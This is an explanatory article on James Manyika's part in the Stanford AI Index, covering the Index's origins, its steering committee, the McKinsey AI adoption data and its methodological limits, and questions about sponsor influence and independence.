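# James Manyika and the Stanford AI Index

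## How the AI Index began, 2014 to 2017

James Manyika is President for Research, Labs, Technology & Society at Google and its parent company Alphabet, according to *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. He studied AI and robotics, mathematics and computer science at Oxford, where he earned a doctorate. He spent more than 25 years at the consultancy McKinsey & Company and ran its economic research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, for 13 of them, according to *James Manyika*, a biography from the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2018 he joined the steering committee of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report of data on AI's technical progress, economics, policy and public attitudes.

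The Index was in its second year by then. Other people had conceived it, raised the money and published a first edition, so the history of its founding is mostly about them.

### The hundred-year study

The Index grew out of a slower Stanford project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, convened a panel on AI's possible long-term effects on society. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for a single study, and Horvitz proposed a series of studies over a century. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014, and Eric and Mary Horvitz endowed it. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, date the launch to December 2014. Both were AI100 insiders. Barbara Grosz of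 Harvard was the first chair of its standing committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the panel that wrote its first report.

AI100 has a standing committee with rotating members, which oversees the project, picks the theme of each report and recruits someone to lead it. Every five years, a new study panel writes a report. The first panel had 17 members and published its report in September 2016, on how AI might change life in North American cities by 2030. The second, in 2021, answered 12 "standing questions" that the committee wanted later panels to answer again, so that readers could compare reports. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired its panel, according to Stanford HAI's notice for a talk on the report, also titled *AI Goes Mainstream*. Smith (2026) explains in *AI100 longitudinal study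 examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel answered the 12 questions and compared its answers with those of 2021.

Manyika has also sat on the standing committee, but the only firm date for his membership is September 2021. AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), lists him among the committee's 13 members that month, with McKinsey as his employer. He was probably not an original member. *Computer science professor helps launch 100-year study on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a notice from the University of British Columbia, describes the original committee as seven academic experts. AI100 names five former members whose terms began in 2015, and Grosz makes six. The seventh was more likely Russ Altman, the Stanford bioengineer who became AI100's faculty director, than a McKinsey partner. Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that the committee had grown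 to include more people from the social sciences and humanities, and Manyika may have joined during that expansion.

It is even less clear when Manyika's term on the AI100 standing committee ended. Aspen Ideas Festival's *James Manyika*, a biography from his McKinsey years, describes him as a current member. The CFR biography, which dates from his time at Google, says he "has also served", which suggests but doesn't confirm that his term is over. It also calls the body the "steering committee of the hundred-year study", which makes it easy to confuse AI100's standing committee with the AI Index's steering committee, especially since Manyika has belonged to both.

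The 2021 panel thanked the AI100 standing committee for setting the report's direction and for comments on "everything from tone to detailed word choices", but did not say which members made which comments.

### "Flying blind"

AI was already moving too fast for a review every five years, though that interval suits a hundred-year project. Grosz and Stone recall that AI100 had expected to spend several years on its first report. Within a few months of the launch, public interest in AI had risen so sharply that the committee had to shorten the schedule.

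Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, sat on the standing committee from 2015 to 2017. In *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, Stanford News' account of the Index's launch, he said that people discussing AI were in many ways "flying blind" because they lacked the data to judge how much was going on. Conference attendance and investment were growing, but anyone who wanted to know by how much had to gather the numbers from separate sources. Shoham wanted a shared set of measurements, updated each year, that people could base their arguments on. Altman agreed, and AI100 provided seed money.

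The Index that Shoham's group built is closer to a statistical yearbook than to a single measure. It collects separate series that readers have to weigh against each other themselves. The launch story likened it, too generously, to gross domestic product and the S&P 500, which track the American economy and stock market. GDP can add up very different goods because they all have prices, and the S&P 500 does the same for companies. AI has no common unit like price, so nobody can add a thousand research papers to a five-point gain in speech recognition.

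### The four founders

Shoham, by then a professor emeritus, conceived the Index and formed a steering committee of himself and three others. Raymond Perrault was a computer scientist at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, and is still on the committee as one of its two chairs. Erik Brynjolfsson directed the Initiative on the Digital Economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had written AI100's first report with 16 others. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI, then a research laboratory about two years old.

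Their jobs suggest what each of them brought. Brynjolfsson was the economist, and the report would rely heavily on investment and hiring figures. Clark was the only one who worked for a young, leading AI laboratory, the kind whose results the Index would track. Perrault, like Shoham, had long experience in AI research. This is inference, because neither Stanford News nor MIT IDE's *AI Experts Launch Data Index, Report* (2017), the announcement from Brynjolfsson's own centre, recorded who handled which part, beyond identifying Shoham as the originator. The committee also hired a project manager, Calvin LeGassick.

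### The first report

The first AI Index, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), came out in December 2017. Its "Volume of activity" category covers papers, course enrolments, conference attendance, startups, venture capital and job openings. The "Technical performance" category covers how good the systems are, measured by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing systems. The tasks include recognising objects in images, answering questions and proving mathematical theorems.

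Another part, "derivative measures", looked at how the trends related to one another. The team tried out an "AI Vibrancy Index", which combined academic and industrial trends into a single measure of how lively the field was. They sensibly labelled it exploratory, since such a figure depends on how much weight each trend is given. The report also discussed where machines were approaching human performance and why such comparisons are hard to make. In an "Expert Forum", outside commentators, including the MIT roboticist Daniela Rus, added their opinions.

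Among the headline numbers, active US AI startups had increased 14-fold since 2000, and annual venture capital investment in them sixfold. Gray reported in *These charts will change how you see the rise of artificial intelligence*, a summary for the World Economic Forum, that nearly 20,000 AI papers were published in 2016, nine times as many as two decades earlier. Enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine learning course had grown 45-fold in 30 years.

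Ninefold growth in 20 years is about 12% a year, and 45-fold growth in 30 years is about 13.5%, so the second trend was only slightly steeper than the first despite its much larger multiple. The apparent rise in AI investment also depends on the starting year. Venture capital of every kind was plentiful in 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom, and a later starting point could have made the rise look quite different.

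The 2017 team found that image and speech recognition had approached or passed human-level performance. They also cited a study from that year in which a system identified skin cancer as well as a dermatologist could. But Shoham told Stanford News that computers still lacked the common sense "of even a 5-year-old".

The report's largest gap was geographical. All four founders worked at American institutions, and most of the people and companies in their data were also based in the US. The enrolment figures came from Stanford, Berkeley, Georgia Tech and other US universities. The report included job listings from Britain and Canada and a worldwide count of robot imports, but almost nothing on Chinese research or investment. The team acknowledged this in a line that Gray quotes, "China today is astounding but outside the scope of this report". Shoham agreed at the launch that the Index was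 too centred on the US and needed a wider range of voices. The investment figures also covered venture capital but left out what governments and large corporations were spending on AI themselves.

AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news platform Toutiao paid for this first edition. The data came from a longer list of organizations, including the academic publisher Elsevier, the job sites Indeed and Monster, the startup database Crunchbase and two teams at Google. Google was both a funder and a data supplier before Manyika joined the Index's committee, and years before he worked for the company, so he did not bring Google into the Index.

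### Who does the work

The Index has moved since 2017 and now belongs to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI), which opened in 2019 to fund and carry out research on AI and its effects on people. The institute also teaches executives and policymakers. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) gives its publisher, in its suggested citation, as the "Human-Centered AI Initiative", the name used before the initiative became an institute. Stanford HAI now also houses AI100. In its annual report for 2025, Stanford HAI announced that it would combine with Stanford Data Science to form a single institute.

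According to Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, a steering committee of academic and industry experts leads the Index, and HAI produces it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 18 committee members, including Manyika. The staff consists of an editor-in-chief, Sha Sajadieh, and a research manager, Loredana Fattorini, who work with three affiliated researchers and two student researchers. Seven organisations supplied data, among them LinkedIn, the research group Epoch AI and McKinsey. HAI thanks its supporting partners on a separate page from the data suppliers, though one company can be both, as Google was in 2017.

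The author list does not keep these roles entirely separate. In 2018 the recommended citation named the nine committee members first and the project manager, Zoe Bauer, last. By 2026 Sajadieh and Fattorini led a list of 23 names, followed by the two chairs, one more committee member from Stanford and the three affiliated researchers. The other 15 committee members came last in nearly alphabetical order, which people usually use when they do not mean to rank names.

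Everyone on the committee, including Manyika, is correctly cited as an author of the report. The citation shows that they served on the committee and put their names to the result, but not that any one of them wrote a given page. AI100's recommended citation for its 2021 report names the 17 panel members and leaves out the standing committee, even though a line at the foot of the page credits both bodies as authors. Manyika was on a supervising committee in both projects, but only the Index's citation includes his name.

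In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI also thanks contributors to each chapter for "data, analysis, advice, and expert commentary". These credits are more informative than the author list, but they don't distinguish people who supplied a dataset from people who read a draft. Five people appear under every chapter: Sajadieh, Fattorini, the chairs Perrault and Yolanda Gil, and Vanessa Parli, the Stanford committee member near the top of the citation. Most other committee members appear under one to three chapters, generally close to their own fields.

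The author list and the chapter credits don't match. Both student researchers have chapter credits but are not listed as authors. Two committee members, Terah Lyons and Jack Clark, are authors without chapter credits. Clark is also one of the four founders.

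## Manyika joins from the McKinsey Global Institute, 2018 to 2021

The AI Index's steering committee grew from four members to nine for the second edition, which came out in December 2018. James Manyika joined from the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI). The other new members were Juan Carlos Niebles, who works on computer vision at Stanford; Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits; John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost of Stanford; and Barbara Grosz, the first chair of AI100's standing committee.

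All nine worked at American institutions, so the larger committee did little to address the complaint that the Index was too centred on the US. The data improved more, as Shoham and colleagues collected enrolment figures from 12 universities outside the US and broke down AI papers by region. In 2017 Europe produced 28% of the AI papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, compared with 25% for China and 17% for the US.

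McKinsey also supplied a survey on companies' use of AI, with respondents in 108 countries, and MGI counted how often politicians in three countries mentioned AI. Shoham and colleagues thank three McKinsey employees, Heather Hanselman, Daniella Seiler and Jake Silberg, for this help. Manyika joined in the same year that both datasets arrived and may have helped to arrange them, but he isn't credited with the work itself.

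### How McKinsey measured adoption

McKinsey ran the survey online from 6 to 16 February 2018. It invited 20,466 people, and about one in ten (2,135) replied, each answering for a whole organisation. McKinsey asked about nine AI capabilities, including machine learning, computer vision, physical robots and "robotic process automation" (software that does repetitive office tasks). For each, respondents could say that their organisation did not use it, was piloting it, had embedded it in standard business processes in at least one part of the business, or had embedded it in several parts. They could also say they didn't know.

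The Index team counted either of the two "embedded" answers as adoption and left out pilots. Their charts gave a separate percentage for each capability in each region. McKinsey's own article on the survey, *AI adoption advances, but foundational barriers remain*, reports that 47% of respondents overall said their companies had embedded at least one of the nine capabilities.

That is a percentage of respondents, not companies, although MGI's Michael Chui wrote in a comment for the 2018 edition that "about half of all companies" had embedded AI. The respondents came from a panel of more than 30,000 registered users of McKinsey's website who had volunteered for its research. They probably worked at more technology-minded companies than average, which would push the figure up. They also ranged from executives to ordinary employees, and some may not have known what other departments were doing.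 Shoham and colleagues mention this last problem in their appendix.

McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP so that countries with high response rates wouldn't dominate the total. The weighting can't correct for differences between people who join the survey panel and those who don't.

It also gives a few people a great deal of influence. Only 35 respondents answered for organisations in China, compared with 803 in Europe and 479 in North America. Even a random sample of 35 people has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. China produced roughly a sixth of the world's GDP but only 1.6% of the answers, so each answer from China counted about ten times as much as the average answer in the global figure. The Index team sensibly included China in a group of 189 respondents from developing markets rather than charting it alone.

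Some of the industry samples were nearly as small. McKinsey reported that 52% of retail respondents used AI in marketing and sales, which is about 24 of the 46 people in the retail sample.

### From 47% to 88%

McKinsey has repeated the survey every year, and its adoption figure has become one of the Index's most prominent numbers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures since 2018 and the changes in what McKinsey counted. The 2017 figure comes from McKinsey's article on the 2018 survey.

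| Survey year | Share of respondents | What counted as using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20% | Using AI in a core part of the business or at scale |
| 2018 | 47% | Embedding at least one AI capability in business processes or products |
| 2019 | 58% | As in 2018 |
| 2020 | 50% | Adopting AI in at least one business function |
| 2021 | 56% | As in 2020 |
| 2022 | 50% | As in 2020 |
| 2023 | 55% | As in 2020 |
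| 2024 | 72%, then 78% | As in 2020 (two surveys) |
| 2025 | 88% | Regularly using AI in at least one business function |
| 2026 | 89% | As in 2025 |

The figures for 2018 and 2019 are fairly comparable, since McKinsey asked about nine capabilities in both years. One small difference is that the answer choices in 2018 mentioned only business processes, while McKinsey's *Global AI Survey*, its report on the 2019 results, refers to "a process or product". Some of the 11-point rise could therefore come from companies that had AI only in their products.

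*The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) contains both figures. Its economy chapter correctly gives the 58% as a share of 2,360 respondents, but its highlights page gives it as "58% of large companies surveyed", although McKinsey had not limited the figure to large companies.

Reported AI adoption dropped to 50% in 2020, but McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2020* (2020) warns that the company had asked about adoption differently the year before. Readers therefore can't tell from the two figures whether adoption rose or fell.

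McKinsey kept its 2020 definition through 2024, so the jump in adoption from 55% in 2023 to 78% in the second survey of 2024 is the best evidence of real growth in the series. The jump came as generative AI, which produces text, images and code, was spreading through workplaces. Changes to the list of capabilities are a less likely explanation, because the list had already grown from nine in 2018 to 15 in 2022, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022), and adoption in 2022 was still only 50%.

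In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI reports that organisational adoption "rose to 88%". This matches McKinsey's 2025 result, which *AI at work but not at scale*, also from McKinsey, describes as ten points higher than in 2024. PPC Land's trade press report *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* gives the sample as 1,993 people in 105 nations. By then McKinsey was counting regular use in at least one business function and no longer required AI to be part of a standard business process. A company whose marketing staff often drafted copy with a chatbot could presumably qualify.

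So the 47% and the 88% measure different things, and the 41-point gap between them is not a reliable measure of growth. In 2018 another 30% of respondents said their companies were piloting AI, which would bring the total to 77%. Pilots arguably belong in the comparison, because 62% of the organisations using AI in 2025 were still experimenting with it or piloting it. With pilots included, the increase is only 11 points. This comparison is rough too, since a company can be at the pilot stage overall while one department uses AI every day. Adoption probably grew a lot between 2018 and 2025, but the series can't show by how much.

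It also shows little about how deeply companies use AI or what they gain from it. In 2025 only 7% of respondents said their organisations had fully scaled it. The following year, when the adoption figure was 89%, only 37% said AI had improved their operating profit at all. The one-point increase in adoption that year is too small to be meaningful in samples of fewer than 2,000 people.

### Counting AI in three legislatures

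For the 2018 edition, MGI searched the records of the US Congress, the Canadian House of Commons and the UK Parliament for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". Mentions rose sharply in all three after 2016.

The American and British totals are not directly comparable because they use different units. In the US, MGI counted events, such as a debate or the reading of a bill, and each event added one to the total however many people mentioned AI during it. In Canada and the UK, MGI counted separate comments, so a member who spoke about AI and raised it again after somebody else had spoken added two.

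If five members each mentioned AI in two speeches during a debate, that debate would add one to the American count and ten to the British or Canadian count. No standard conversion factor could fix this, because the number of comments per debate varies. Coverage also differed, since the British figures included both houses and the committees, while the Canadian figures left out the Senate.

Shoham and colleagues therefore advised readers to compare years within a country rather than one country with another. Even comparisons between years need some care, because MGI did not count the abbreviations "AI" and "ML", so its totals would miss more mentions as politicians got used to using them.

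In the 2019 edition, mentions of AI in Congress reached a new high, while those in the Canadian and UK parliaments fell from their 2018 peaks. Both countries held general elections late in 2019, which reduced the time their parliaments sat, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean politicians had lost interest.

### AI and the UN's development goals

The 2019 edition had three times as many datasets as the year before. In one of its headline findings, which came from MGI, Perrault and colleagues reported that AI could contribute to all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of aims for 2030 that includes reducing poverty and improving health. MGI had identified uses of AI that could help with about half of the goals' 169 targets.

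This was closer to Manyika's own research than the survey or the legislature counts. It drew on MGI's 2018 discussion paper *Notes from the AI frontier: Applying AI for social good*, which Manyika co-wrote with Michael Chui and other McKinsey colleagues. Perrault and colleagues credit two other people at MGI, Monique Tuin and Jake Silberg, for help with the 2019 edition.

MGI and Noble Intelligence, McKinsey's humanitarian AI initiative, had built a library of about 160 possible uses of AI. They looked for social problems that AI might help to solve, and also went through a list of 18 AI capabilities to see which problems each one suited. They then matched the uses to the UN's goals and targets, and found the most uses in health. For example, Noble Intelligence and a partner organisation developed an algorithm to identify children at risk of missing their measles vaccination, so that doctors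 could spend more time with those families.

The finding is about AI's potential. The researchers were looking for places where AI could help, and a positive answer was likely because a goal as broad as better health or peaceful societies will nearly always contain one. They had found AI in use, in some form, for only about a third of the cases in the library. They also wrote that AI alone could not meet any of the targets and that few large-scale deployments existed.

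MGI also had not set out to weigh these benefits against harms to the same goals. Perrault and colleagues ended the chapter by asking how to measure AI's threats to society as well as its opportunities.

### One number for a whole field

The 2018 edition also brought back the AI Vibrancy Index, the experimental single measure from the first report. The team combined three series: AI papers in Scopus, enrolment in introductory AI and machine learning courses at several American universities, and venture capital investment in American AI startups. They divided each year's figure by the figure for 2010, so that every series started at 1, and then took an average with equal weights:

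Vibrancy = (papers + enrolment + venture capital) ÷ 3

The three series have equal weights, but the one that has grown most has the most influence on the index. Suppose, with invented figures, that papers have doubled since 2010, enrolment has quadrupled and venture capital has grown 15-fold. The index is (2 + 4 + 15) ÷ 3 = 7, and venture capital supplies 15 of the 21 points in the sum. If investment then falls by a third, to 10, the index drops 24%, to about 5.3, which would look like a slump in the whole field even though papers and enrolment hadn't changed. If the number of papers doubles instead, from 2 to 4, the index rises by less than 10%, to about 7.7.

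A geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, would avoid this. With the same invented figures it gives about 4.9, and doubling any one series raises the result by 26%. It would still not settle whether doubling course enrolment should matter as much as doubling investment.

Shoham and colleagues acknowledged that venture capital dominated the real index too, and invited readers to download the data and choose their own weights. But the investment series was the hardest to check, because it came from a proprietary database that the team could not publish. When they examined a sample of 109 of its AI companies, only 62% appeared to develop AI systems themselves, while the rest probably just used them.

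In 2019 the team turned the idea into the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website for comparing countries. It covered 28 countries and 34 indicators, each scaled from 0 to 100, with 100 being the highest value in the world. Users could set the weight of every indicator with a slider or choose one of three presets: equal weights, only totals, or only per-person figures.

The choice could reverse a ranking. China scored 100 for total AI journal papers and France 9, but per person France scored 21 and China 12. Perrault and colleagues had chosen not to publish a single official ranking, which was a good decision because the weights affect the order so much.

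The presets still involved choices. Research and development accounted for 21 of the 34 indicators, so equal weights favoured countries strong in research. The team also did not fill gaps in the data. China, for instance, had no figures for the three gender indicators, so its results reflected only the other two categories. Stanford HAI still runs the tool, which now covers 36 countries.

### The 2019 workshop

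The team had run into enough of these problems that on 30 October 2019 the Index brought more than 150 experts to Stanford for a workshop on measuring AI. Manyika served on the ten-person organising committee with Shoham, Grosz and the economist Susan Athey, who gave the opening talk. Mishra, Clark and Perrault summarised more than 40 presentations in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) and identified six problems.

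The most basic question was how to define AI. The answer affects every count of papers, companies, jobs and investment. For the Index's 2018 edition, the publisher Elsevier had identified AI papers with about 800 keywords and a classifier trained on examples that experts had chosen. Elsevier found about twice as many papers as the 2017 edition had, and about half as many as a Chinese report that used a different database.

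Workshop participants also discussed how to measure technical progress. A system can improve greatly on a benchmark without getting much better at the underlying task. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave the example of a sentence beginning "Father Chrostmas is also known as". A person would ignore the misspelling and answer "Santa Claus", while the language systems of the time could easily fail. Researchers also tend to drop benchmarks once they become easy, which makes it hard to track progress over many years.

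Participants wanted to learn more from publication data than the number of papers. They wanted to separate new ideas from small improvements, identify authors' countries and genders reliably, and trace research from invention to real-world use.

Economic effects were even harder to measure. Much of what companies put into AI, such as skills, data and new ways of working, has no market price. Erik Brynjolfsson pointed out that the benefits can also take years to appear, because companies have to reorganise before AI makes them more productive. That is one reason a survey of adoption is a poor guide to AI's economic value.

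Mishra and colleagues found that nobody knew clearly which organisations were using AI for social good, or where. MGI's Monique Tuin spoke about the UN goals at the workshop, but this lack of information about who uses AI for social good also limits what MGI's library can show.

The sixth problem was how to measure the risks of AI systems already in use, including surveillance, fake videos and autonomous weapons. Governments keep much of the information about weapons secret. Harms such as loss of privacy are hard to measure in any one community, even when the systems that cause them are publicly known.

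Mishra and colleagues did not solve these problems, and most of their paper consists of questions for other researchers. The paper came out in September 2020, a year without an edition of the Index. The list of editions on Stanford HAI's web page *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018) skips from 2019 to 2021. In the page's description of the 2021 report, the team says that it "significantly expanded the amount of data available" and worked with more outside organisations to calibrate the data.

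## Manyika at Google and his ties to Stanford, 2022 to 2026

James Manyika left McKinsey for Google between September 2021, when AI100 still listed McKinsey as his employer, and March 2022. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists him under the McKinsey Global Institute. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) and later editions list him under Google and the University of Oxford. He is a visiting professor in Oxford's school of government, according to a biography from Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy.

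Manyika's title at Google varies by source. Nuwer's *James Manyika* (2026), a Scientific American interview from June, calls him senior vice president for research, labs, technology and society. The ITU profile calls him president for the same four areas. Both are probably right, since Schmidt Sciences gives "Senior Vice President" as his rank, reporting to the chief executive, and "President" as the name of the job. Stanford HAI's profile gives an older version of the title without "Labs", the division where Google tries out new AI products.

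Manyika, who studied AI's effects on the economy while at McKinsey, now oversees research at Google. The Index compares Google's models with those of its rivals, and Google has helped pay for the Index since 2017.

### His chapter credits

Manyika does not appear in the 2021 edition's acknowledgements, and Brittany Presten is the only person from McKinsey who does. Since 2022 the Index team has thanked contributors by chapter, which shows more clearly where each committee member helped. The table covers the 2022 report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) and *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the 2026 edition.

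| Edition | Chapters that credit Manyika | Number of people with a credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The Economy and Education | 17 |
| 2023 | The Economy | 19 |
| 2024 | Economy | 21 |
| 2024 | Science and Medicine | 9 |
| 2025 | Science and Medicine | 36 |
| 2026 | Economy | 29 |
| 2026 | Science | 11 |

His economics credits fit his years at MGI, and his science credits fit his work at Google. The most informative credit is probably the one from 2024, when the Index first included a science and medicine chapter. Five of the nine people credited were Index staff, student researchers or committee members who worked across most of the report. Manyika was one of the other four, so he may have had some influence on what the new chapter covered, though a credit can also mean only that he commented on a draft.

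Manyika is not credited on any chapter about AI ethics, responsible AI or policy. His absence from the policy chapter is a little surprising, because he was vice chair of the US National AI Advisory Committee and co-chaired the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The team gives no reason for it. He may have stayed away because he works for Google, or the chapter may already have had enough contributors.

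McKinsey's survey stayed in the Index after Manyika left the firm, so whatever part he played in bringing McKinsey's data to the Index, the arrangement no longer depended on his working there. In 2022, Stanford HAI thanked Presten and a colleague for MGI's data, and it has credited Presten in every edition since.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), a paper about the Index's website for comparing countries, also thanks Manyika and five other committee members for "ongoing guidance".

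### The science chapter

In 2026 the Index gave science and medicine separate chapters, and Manyika was credited on the science chapter. Stanford HAI developed that chapter with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Manyika co-chairs the philanthropy's AI2050 programme, which funds researchers working on how AI can benefit society. Stanford HAI does not explain how the collaboration came about, and Manyika's position at AI2050 is not evidence that he arranged it.

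Google's work is prominent in the Index's coverage of science. In 2024 the headline examples of scientific progress were two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaDev, which found faster ways to sort data, and GNoME, which helps discover new materials. The 2025 headline was about scientific prizes, including a Nobel Prize in chemistry that two DeepMind researchers shared with an American academic. Someone with no connection to Google could easily have made the same choices, since DeepMind is one of the leading groups in the field. But a Google executive was credited for both chapters, and readers can't tell whether he suggested any of the examples.

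The 2026 chapter is more restrained than Manyika's public statements. He told Nuwer that scientists can "condense hundreds of years of research into months or even days". Two months earlier, Stanford HAI had reported that leading models scored below 20% on replicating research in astrophysics. The two statements are compatible, because Manyika was describing the best cases and AI was improving quickly.

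The summary line of Manyika (2026), *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives*, a post on Google's blog, is "The true measure of AI is who it helps." The Index mostly measures other things, such as papers, investment, benchmark scores and laws. The closest it has come to measuring who AI helps may have been MGI's library of socially useful AI applications in 2019, which was largely about potential.

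### A larger committee

The steering committee had nine members in the 2022 edition, 11 in 2023 and 2024, and 13 in 2025. On 20 January 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) announced six more:

- Russ Altman, the Stanford bioengineer who also led AI100
- Carla Brodley, who works on widening access to computing at Northeastern University
- Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden
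- Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota and applies it to climate and health care
- Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a former chief AI adviser at the US standards institute NIST
- Dan Weld of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit

None of the six came from a company that sells AI. Two academics, John Etchemendy and Katrina Ligett, left at the same time. The committee is still mostly American. The main exceptions are Dignum and Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Dignum had also served on the UN advisory body that Manyika co-chaired.

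The committee changed again later in the year. In late November 2026, Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* listed Yolanda Gil and Silvio Savarese as co-chairs, with Savarese also marked "Chair-Elect". Clark had become an emeritus member, and Raymond Perrault, who had co-chaired the April report with Gil, was no longer listed. The Index's home page still listed Perrault as co-chair, but it was probably out of date, because it also gave Gil the title "Chair-Elect" from the 2025 edition.

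Of the nine people on the committee when Manyika joined in 2018, five are still active members: Manyika, Shoham, Brynjolfsson, Niebles and Lyons.

### His other posts at Stanford

Manyika is on Stanford HAI's advisory council and a distinguished fellow at the institute. Schmidt Sciences describes him as co-chair of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which studies how digital technology changes work and business.

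His biographies list these titles without explaining the duties. An advisory council normally advises an institute's leaders and doesn't run its projects, while a distinguished fellowship is usually an honour. Manyika's role as co-chair of the Digital Economy Lab is harder to interpret, but Brynjolfsson directs the lab, so Manyika presumably oversees or advises it.

These ties overlap with his work on the Index. Manyika advises Stanford HAI, which houses the Index, and also sits on the Index's committee. He and Brynjolfsson have served together on that committee since 2018, and both have credits for the economics chapters in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026. This overlap is not unusual for a senior figure in a small field, but it means that counting his Stanford titles would exaggerate how many separate connections he has there.

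### Who has paid for the Index

Google was one of the Index's first funders, about four years before it hired Manyika. By 2020 the Index had more sponsors, and Mishra and colleagues named McKinsey, Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and two professional services firms, Genpact and PwC. Three of the six had a direct link to the steering committee. Manyika worked for McKinsey, Clark worked for OpenAI, and Shoham had co-founded AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models. By this measure, the Index was closer to its sponsors before Manyika joined Google than after.

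Later the Index also drew on money from outside the industry. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records a $78,000 grant in September 2021 from the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* lists five supporting partners for the 2024 edition: Google, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation and Quid, a data company that also supplied data for the report. McKinsey was by then on a separate list of analytics and research partners.

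In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI shows its supporting partners only as logos. *AI Index*, an unofficial wiki about the Index, lists the same five partners as in 2024, plus Infosys, an Indian technology company. The wiki is a weak source, but its list is plausible.

The 2024 list has no amounts, so it doesn't show whether Google paid for a large or small part of the Index. The size of that share matters because a project has more reason to please a sponsor if it would close without that sponsor's money than if it has many small donors.

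### How independent is it?

On the project's home page, *AI Index*, Stanford HAI calls the Index "an independent initiative" and promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data. The meaning of "independent" has changed somewhat. In 2018, Shoham and colleagues called the Index an independent project under AI100, which described its place within Stanford. By 2026, Stanford HAI was making a broader claim, writing that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it and that the Index "remains independent".

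The committee's make-up supports that claim better now than when Manyika moved to Google. In 2022, four of the nine members had ties to companies that develop AI: Clark at Anthropic, Manyika at Google, Niebles at Salesforce and Shoham at AI21 Labs. Only three had purely academic affiliations. All four were still members in the April 2026 edition, but the committee had grown to 18, and 11 had purely academic affiliations.

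A committee chair probably has more influence than an ordinary member. Clark was co-chair from 2019 to 2024 and worked at OpenAI or Anthropic for most of that time. Savarese, one of the co-chairs in November 2026, is chief scientist at Salesforce Research. Manyika has never chaired the committee, so Clark and Savarese are clearer cases of industry influence on the Index.

The Index has also published findings that AI companies would not have welcomed. In the 2023 edition, Clark and Perrault warned that "a small set of private sector actors" increasingly defined AI. In 2022, industry produced 32 significant machine learning models and universities produced only three. The warning is more credible because Clark had co-founded one of those companies.

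In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI criticised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name for testing their models on different responsible AI benchmarks, which made the models' risks hard to compare. Google and OpenAI were supporting partners that year, and an Anthropic co-founder co-directed the Index and was credited on the chapter. In 2026 the co-chairs wrote that leading AI laboratories were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm developers' results.

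The AI Index has also included unwelcome coverage of Google. The 2021 edition listed the company's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru among the five AI ethics topics that got the most news attention in 2020. The 2022 edition, the first published after Manyika joined Google, reported that a model with 280 billion parameters produced 29% more toxic text in tests than a much smaller one. The summary didn't name the larger model, which was Gopher, from Google's sister company DeepMind.

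This is good evidence that sponsors and committee members could not block every criticism, but weaker evidence that they had no influence. Many of the findings concern the whole industry and so do little harm to any one company. Readers also see only what the team published, so they could not tell if a committee member had talked the team out of a new measurement.

Influence could also come through the data. Two of the 2026 edition's seven data suppliers, LinkedIn and GitHub, belong to Microsoft. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and at least five of the 18 people credited for the 2026 chapter on responsible AI worked there. In *Support Us*, the research group Epoch AI lists a joint report with the AI Index on the cost of developing AI, as well as model evaluations for Google DeepMind and work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. These suppliers know the field well partly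 because they work with the companies in it, so the Index would struggle to replace them with people who have no such ties.

Stanford HAI discloses committee members' affiliations, though not always consistently. The April 2026 report lists Niebles's affiliation with Salesforce and Shoham's with AI21 Labs, while the November web page lists only their Stanford posts. The two men may have left the companies, but the page also lists Manyika's old title and a former job for Lyons, so it may be out of date.

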